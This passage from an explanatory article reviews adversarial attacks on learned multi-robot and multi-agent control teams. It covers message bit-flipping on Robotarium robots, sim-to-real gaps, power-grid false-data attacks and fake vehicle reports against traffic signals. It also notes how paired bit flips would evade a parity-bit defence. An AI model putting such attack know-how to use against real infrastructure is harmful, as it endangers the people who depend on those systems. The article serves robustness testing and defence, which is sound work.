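The physical tests took place in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Its robots are miniature two-wheeled vehicles on a testbed of 130 by 90 centimetres, and an overhead camera tracks their positions. Wu and colleagues report that their attack reduced the team's reward by 465 per cent in simulation and by 201 per cent on the robots. The baseline for both figures is random flipping, not an unattacked team.

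A reduction can exceed 100 per cent when rewards can be negative. For example, a fall from 10 to −10 is a reduction of 200 per cent. On the robots, the average reward was already negative under random flipping. In predator-capture-prey, it fell from −0.18 to −0.71, a loss of 0.53, which is 294 per cent of 0.18.

Such percentages depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward in a fixed-length episode changes the percentages, but not which behaviour is best.

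| Task on the robots | Random flips | Learned flips | Reduction | Reduction after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-capture-prey | −0.18 | −0.71 | 294% | 65% |
| Speaker-listener | −0.21 | −0.43 | 105% | 28% |
| Predator-prey with limited sight | −0.02 | −0.78 | 3,800% | 78% |

The last row uses averages calculated from the four robots' individual results, because the paper's summary seems to contain errors. The summary repeats the predator-capture-prey figures for the learned attack, and it gives 0.02 for random flipping, although the individual results average −0.02.

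Wu and colleagues describe 201 per cent as an average over all three tasks, but the first two tasks average 200 per cent and all three average about 1,400 per cent. The published figure therefore probably leaves out the third task, where the baseline is so close to zero that a percentage is meaningless.

The 465 and 201 per cent figures have different baselines, so they are not evidence that the attack lost more than half its strength on hardware. A baseline slightly nearer zero could have reversed their order. The 14.29 per cent gain for MIR3 needs the same caution if its reward is also based on distance.

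The time robots spent in contact with their targets is easier to interpret, since zero means the robots never reached them. The Robotarium forbids real collisions, so the researchers drew a circle around each recorded position and counted overlaps. Contact was clearly lower under the learned attack than under random flipping in all three tasks. It fell from 0.34 to 0 in the speaker-listener task, from 0.29 to 0.05 in predator-capture-prey, and from 0.20 to practically zero for the predators with limited sight.

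However, each average covers only three episodes. Even if all three episodes with learned flips went worse than all three with random flips, that order would occur by chance one time in 20. Agreement across three tasks makes chance a less likely explanation, but three episodes are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

The published ± values don't help much with this. The contact figure is 0.34 ± 0.47, and 0.47 is the standard deviation of yes-or-no readings when 34 per cent are "yes". The ± value therefore seems to describe variation between time steps, and consecutive steps in one episode are far from independent.

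### Could an outsider have done this?

In both experiments, the attackers knew more than an outsider probably would. AMI trained in a simulator that contained the exact policies later put on the robots. The attack still worked with real friction and imperfect sensing, but the test doesn't show whether it would work if the attacker had only a rough copy of the team's policies or a simulator with the wrong wheel speed.

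The attack by Wu and colleagues does work through copies, so it is more convincing on this point. But collecting the recordings could be slow. Their training buffer holds about a million time steps, or roughly 10,500 episodes of 100 steps. If the attacker needed that many and each episode took a minute, recording them from physical robots would take about a week nonstop. Wu and colleagues also warn that a team might notice someone collecting the data.

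An attacker would also have to intercept the messages between the robots. Wu and colleagues describe altering the message bits that the policies receive, but not breaking into a wireless link. They suggest defending against the attack by adding a parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in a message is odd or even. It would catch a single flipped bit but miss any two flips in the same message, so an attacker who knew about it could flip bits in pairs. The cryptographic checks mentioned earlier would be much harder to evade.

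The small arenas affect the two attacks differently. An AMI attacker has to stay where its victims can observe it. It can never get far from them in a small enclosure, but in a large warehouse it might have to find them first. Flipped messages would work anywhere within radio range. However, the robots in the Robotarium also had accurate positions from an overhead camera. Robots that had to estimate their own positions might depend more on messages and be disrupted more by the attack, or they might fail so often without an attack that the attack's effect would be hard to see.

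### Physical attacks since 2023

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of either experiment, or a newer test that used an attack learned in simulation on a team of physical robots with learned policies. A small robotics study would be easy to miss, however.

Related work mostly concerns other kinds of team or attack. On hostile robots, the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) covers methods for planning and reaching agreement despite dishonest members. One method gives physical robots digital tokens, which misbehaving robots use up until they can no longer influence the others. In *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use false written claims to attack robots controlled by language models.

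The closest recent hardware test is in *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026). Three robots learned a shared three-dimensional map of their surroundings by exchanging neural networks. A hostile robot replaced most of the messages on one robot's outgoing links with a network trained on an altered scene. The other robots' map then included nonexistent objects and was missing some real ones.

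The attacked map's network ended up almost identical to the hostile one, with a distance of 0.028 between their weights, compared with 0.912 without an attack. A defence that excludes robots the team has learned to distrust kept the false objects out. The result shows that false messages can corrupt what physical robots learn together. It adds little evidence about whether attacks like AMI transfer to hardware, because the robots were learning a map rather than a policy for acting together, the attack disrupted them during that learning, and the attacker hadn't learned its behaviour by trial and error in a simulator.

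## How far do simulation results predict working systems?

Most published scores for attacked teams come from simulators. How well they predict results on hardware depends on the sim-to-real gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, write it as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi)$$

where $\psi_s$ is the score of policy $\pi$ in the simulator and $\psi_r$ is its score on the physical system, by the same measure. If a gathering team earns 10 in simulation and 8 on real robots, the gap is 2. For collisions, where lower is better, worse performance on hardware makes the gap negative.

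*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) calls the absolute size of this difference the performance gap and uses "reality gap" for the differences between the two environments. Either gap can be large while the other is small. A wrong value for floor friction doesn't affect a drone in flight, but a small error in how objects collide can ruin a policy that learned to exploit it.

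The environments differ in several ways:

- **Sensing:** real readings are noisy, late and incomplete, while a simulator may supply perfect ones.
- **Actuation:** motors don't deliver exactly the force that the policy requests. A battery's voltage drops under load, for instance, which lowers the maximum torque, and few simulators model this.
- **Dynamics:** real parts bend, slip and wear out.
- **Delay:** a command takes effect after the situation has changed. A model car travelling at 0.75 metres per second covers 7.5 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second.
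- **Communication:** messages arrive late or not at all, so teammates may act on different versions of events.

*Transferring Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies for Autonomous Driving using Sim-to-Real* (Candela, Parada and colleagues, 2022) points out that the gap between simulation and reality is harder to close for a team than for one robot, because a team must collaborate and synchronise. A car that brakes late is an unexpected obstacle for the car behind, which also reacts with a delay.

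### Three cars in three settings

*Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between simulation and hardware for a small team of model cars. Zero-shot transfer means training a policy in simulation and then running it on hardware without further training. The researchers trained three policies at a single intersection, all with one learning method, SigmaRL, which is based on MAPPO. Each policy then drove three cars around a larger map with a highway loop and ramps.

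The simulation used a simple vehicle model that carries out every command instantly and exactly. The "digital twin" was a more detailed simulator. It modelled imperfect sensors and motors, and its vehicle model was fitted to recordings of the real cars. The physical cars were 22 centimetres long, and an overhead camera tracked their positions. Each of the three policies ran three times from each of three sets of starting positions, giving 27 runs of 18 seconds in each setting.

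| Setting | Collisions per 100 m (mean ± standard deviation) | Metres outside the lane per 100 m | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.37 ± 1.33 | 46.0 | 0.76 m/s |
| Digital twin | 2.10 ± 2.80 | 38.8 | 0.77 m/s |
| Physical lab | 4.49 ± 6.26 | 41.1 | 0.73 m/s |

The three cars together covered about 40 metres in a run, so each collision adds about 2.5 to that run's rate. The average rates correspond to roughly 4 collisions in total in simulation, 24 in the twin and 48 on hardware. A few bad runs account for much of the hardware figure, since the middle half of the hardware runs averaged only 2.45. The difference between the twin and the hardware is about 1.8 standard errors if all 27 runs are independent, which is a generous assumption because they come from only three policies.

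The rise from simulation to digital twin is hard to interpret. In the simulation, the policy's commands act directly on the car. In the twin and the lab, the policy's output becomes a planned path, and a separate controller steers the car along it. Beerwerth and colleagues credit this controller with the better lane keeping there, and it may have affected collisions too. Only the comparison between the twin and the lab keeps the control system the same.

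The simulation looks like the worst of the three settings when scored on lane keeping, so even the direction of the gap depends on which score is used. These cars also drove poorly in all three settings, covering about 40 per cent of their distance outside the lane. The gap might be different for a team that drives better.

The lab can run up to 20 cars, but Beerwerth and colleagues used three because preliminary trials with larger groups, such as five, led to frequent collisions and repeated manual resets. The table may understate the gap for larger teams, since this team size was chosen partly because it was manageable on hardware. The tests also included no attacker, and the cars are 1:18 scale models that usually drive below 2 metres per second, where inertia, friction and delay have different relative effects than in a full-sized car.

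Perfect scores in simulation are even less informative. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compared two ways of training racing drones. Neither produced a crash in simulation, so the simulated crash rates could not show which method would do better in reality. The real drones did crash, but less often when they had learned by racing each other.

### Can a better-tuned simulator close the gap?

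Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Simulate Less, Expect More*, propose a four-step cycle for robot swarms:

1. Measure what the real robots can do.
2. Build a simple simulator from the measurements.
3. Look for useful group behaviours in it.
4. Try them on the robots, and change the simulator or the robots if they fail.

Vega and colleagues deliberately make the simulated robots less capable than the real ones, with worse sensors and less reliable movement. They hope, but do not guarantee, that a swarm that succeeds under these conditions will also succeed in reality.

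*Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning and Real2Sim2Real Transfer* (Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues, 2025) applied the cycle to eight wheeled robots that cost about $80 each. Each robot's controller is just four numbers: a forward speed and a turning speed for when it detects another robot ahead, and another pair for when it doesn't. The paper used evolutionary search rather than reinforcement learning to look for numbers that produce new group behaviours.

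Based on the measurements, the researchers made two main changes to the simulator. They limited robots to 9 centimetres per second instead of 20, because faster robots failed to detect each other in time. They also added friction and adjusted it until simulated collisions looked like real ones. They gave the real robots bumpers, better wheel sensors and a new distance sensor, which replaced one that had missed half of the robots at 25 centimetres.

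| Simulator | Controllers tried on robots | Worked first time | Worked within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 30 | 20 | 27 |
| Default | 18 | 4 | 5 |

The default simulator also produced two behaviours that never worked on the real robots. In one, the swarm followed the walls, which was possible only because simulated robots slid along them without friction. The other was milling, in which robots circle a common centre. It failed because the real robots could not slip past each other when they met head-on. Vega and colleagues had achieved milling with their own real robots, so a result on one kind of robot may not hold for another.

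The improvement is large, but the comparison changed speed, friction and the robots' outline together, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Success meant only that the swarm's overall behaviour looked right, so a simulator could pass this test and still be badly wrong about how often robots collide.

If the attacker in a test is one of the robots, making simulated robots worse than real ones handicaps the attacker as well as the team. The attack may then look weaker than it would be in reality, so a cautious tester would handicap only the team.

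### Why an attack needs its own transfer test

A simulator can accurately predict a team's ordinary performance without predicting how much an attack will hurt it on hardware. Noise can weaken an attack that depends on precise values. Suppose a robot turns left when a sensor reading exceeds 0.50 and right otherwise. The true reading is 0.42, but an attacker adds 0.10 to make it 0.52. In a noiseless simulator, the robot turns the wrong way every time, but noise in a real sensor can bring the reading back below 0.50, so that the robot turns right.

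If the entry also carries random noise on hardware, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the robot turns the wrong way 58 per cent of the time under attack and 21 per cent of the time without one. The attack therefore adds 37 percentage points of wrong turns, compared with 100 in simulation. Delay can have a similar effect, because a false reading computed for one moment may reach the policy when a different one is needed.

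But the same noise can make an attack more harmful by reducing the team's safety margin. Two simulated cars that pass 10 centimetres apart can tolerate a steering error of 6 centimetres, but the same error causes a collision if poor tracking has already brought the physical cars within 5 centimetres of each other.

The way to find out which effect is stronger is to run the team in four conditions: clean and attacked, in the simulator and on hardware. With $C$ for the clean score and $A$ for the attacked score, the quantity of interest is the difference between the two losses:

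$$\Delta = (C_r - A_r) - (C_s - A_s)$$

The subscripts $r$ and $s$ stand for the real and simulated systems. The table gives invented returns for a gathering team, with two possible outcomes on hardware.

| | Clean | Attacked | Loss | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 10 | 6 | 4 | – |
| Physical, if noise blunts the attack | 8 | 7 | 1 | −3 |
| Physical, if the team has less margin | 8 | 2 | 6 | +2 |

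The ordinary sim-to-real gap is 2 in both cases, so a tester could not have used it to predict which would occur. All four scores are necessary. A tester who skipped the clean physical run and compared 7 with the simulated score of 10 would blame the attack for a loss of 3, although it caused a loss of only 1. It is similarly unclear how much loss the 2023 robot attacks caused, because one study reported no clean score on hardware and the other measured its losses against a baseline of random bit flips.

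The physical team can also lose the same percentage as the simulated team but a different number of points. If it fell from 8 to 4.8, it would lose 40 per cent, as in simulation, but only 3.2 points instead of 4. The tester should choose the measure beforehand, preferably one with a natural zero, such as the share of robots that gather. The trained team, attacker, control software and starting positions should be the same in both settings.

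Such a test needs more runs than a measurement of the ordinary gap. Suppose a tester compares the Mobility Lab's digital twin with its physical cars, and attacked runs vary as much as the clean ones did. With 27 runs in each condition, the standard error of $\Delta$ would be about 1.9 collisions per 100 metres, so the test could detect only a difference of nearly 4 or more. With 108 runs in each condition, the standard error would be half as large. At 18 seconds each, 108 runs take about half an hour of driving, plus the time to reset the cars, which a laboratory could manage. Training enough separate policies might take longer.

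### Power grids

No published study appears to meet all four conditions for a learned team that runs a power grid, a vehicle fleet or a traffic system. Research on power grids has come closest, although much of it has been done only in simulation. In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), false data cut a learned controller's average reward by more than 75 per cent in a simulated grid. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) trained an adversary to disconnect power lines and tested it against competition-winning controllers, also in simulation.

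Hardware-in-the-loop testing is a step closer to a working system. It connects control equipment or software to a simulator that runs in real time, so that some delays and communication links are real while the grid is not. Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues (2023), in *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning*, used such a rig for three connected microgrids, which are small local grids with their own power sources. The attacker changes the voltage setting of an inverter, and a learned agent tries to correct it:

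$$V^{\text{set}} = V^{\text{base}} + V^{\text{attack}} + V^{\text{res}}$$

If the normal setting is 1.00 and the attacker subtracts 0.10, an agent that adds 0.08 brings it back to 0.98. Mukherjee and colleagues report that the agents, which had trained in an ordinary simulator, also worked well on the rig.

They take this as evidence of a small sim-to-real gap, which seems too strong. The rig used the same generator and inverter models as the training simulator, so the test could reveal problems with timing and communication but very little about errors in the simulated dynamics. The attack also targeted the inverters and left the agents' own observations alone, so the rig tested the learned team as a defence but did not test how it behaves when the agents themselves are attacked.

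*A Learning Assisted Method for Uncovering Power Grid Generation and Distribution System Vulnerabilities* (2023) used a grid model to train an attacker to switch loads on and off without raising an alarm, then launched the attacks on a real-time rig. The target was apparently a conventional control system.

*A Distributed Malicious Agent Detection Scheme for Resilient Power Apportioning in Microgrids* (2024) put a hostile member into a group that shares out a request for 300 kilowatts among 50 energy sources. The hostile member sends false reports, which are meant to stop the group from agreeing at all in one scenario and to make the honest members deliver only half the power in the other. This is much like an attack on a cooperative team, but the members follow a designed algorithm instead of learned policies.

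Rig tests have included a learned team, a learned attacker and a hostile member, but apparently not all in the same test. Newer defences give more reason to combine them. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (Peivand and Nosratabadi, 2026) proposes learned agents that respond to false data by changing the grid's electrical properties or disconnecting a microgrid. An attacker who fooled those agents might get them to disconnect a healthy microgrid.

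### Vehicle fleets

Researchers have mostly used attacks on vehicle fleets to help policies trained in simulation work on physical vehicles. *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018) added noise to the observations and actions of simulated cars during training, then ran the policies on model cars in a miniature city at the University of Delaware. In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (2019), Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues replaced the random noise with a learned adversary that disturbed the observations and actions. In the miniature city, cars trained this way crossed a roundabout considerably better than cars trained with random noise.

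The adversary was present only in simulation, so the physical result measures how the cars performed without an attack. It shows that training against an attacker can prepare cars for friction and delay, but not how they would cope with an attacker on the miniature roads.

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions a full-sized trial in November 2022 that put learned controllers on 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The trial aimed to smooth traffic flow, not to test resistance to attack.

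### Traffic signals and speed limits

Attacks on learned traffic signals seem to have stayed in simulation. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, October 2026) tests an attack on one learned signal in a SUMO model of a real intersection in Cologne. The attacker sees the traffic on one approach road and adds fake vehicles to the reports from that road. One version of the attack trains an imitation of the controller and uses it to calculate the false reports, while another reports as many vehicles as its limit allows.

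| Attack | Average wait, up to 10 fake vehicles per lane | Average wait, up to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Calculated with an imitation | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always report the maximum | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Random number of fake vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |

The crude rule, which always pushes as hard as possible in one direction, did at least as much damage as the calculated attack. It doesn't rely on precise values, so sensor noise in a working system would probably weaken it less. The attacker would still need a way to send false reports that the system accepts.

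The controller in the table was one of the more vulnerable ones. Across five separately trained controllers, the calculated attack with 10 fake vehicles per lane raised the average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. Even the worst wait in the table is shorter than the 38.9 seconds under a fixed signal plan at the same junction. A city might prefer the learned signal even if attacks were common, provided that real attackers were no more powerful than the simulated one. But an attacker who could alter every input in either direction raised the wait to about 56 seconds.

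The study covers a single junction, so it can't show whether a false report at one signal would mislead its neighbours. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) also covers one junction and leaves sensor failures to future work.

A system that sets highway speed limits provides much better evidence that learned team behaviour can transfer from simulation to ordinary operation. In March 2024, Zhang and colleagues began using a team of learned controllers to run 67 electronic speed-limit signs on 17 miles of Interstate 24. Every sign used the same policy, which they had trained with eight agents on a simulated seven-mile stretch. By the end of April, the system had made about 10 million decisions.

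Zhang and colleagues found that observations varied more between real days than between simulated runs, and differed most between simulation and reality. They conclude that the policy copes well with this mismatch, because fixed safety rules seldom had to override it. The rules left the policy's choice unchanged 81 per cent of the time westbound and 87 per cent eastbound. Without the ten signs that have lower maximum limits, the figure was about 98 per cent in both directions.

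That figure measures how often the policy's choices were acceptable, not whether traffic moved faster or had fewer crashes. The paper reports no attack, and it leaves traffic results to later work, so it gives no sim-to-real gap in a performance score.

The safety rules might even spread the effect of a false sensor reading. A sign may show at most 10 miles per hour more than the next sign down the road. If the reading made one sign show 30 on a clear road with a limit of 70, the three signs before it could show no more than 40, 50 and 60. Another rule ties low limits to the measured traffic speed, but it relies on the same sensors, so the false reading would probably satisfy it too.

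Nobody should test an attack on a busy freeway, but a tester could start more safely with a method Zhang and colleagues used before the launch, when they fed live sensor data to the policy without letting it control the signs. The tester would feed the policy an altered copy of the data and record which speed limits would have changed. This would show how the policy reacts to false readings mixed with real ones, but not how drivers respond to the wrong limits or how their response changes later sensor readings.
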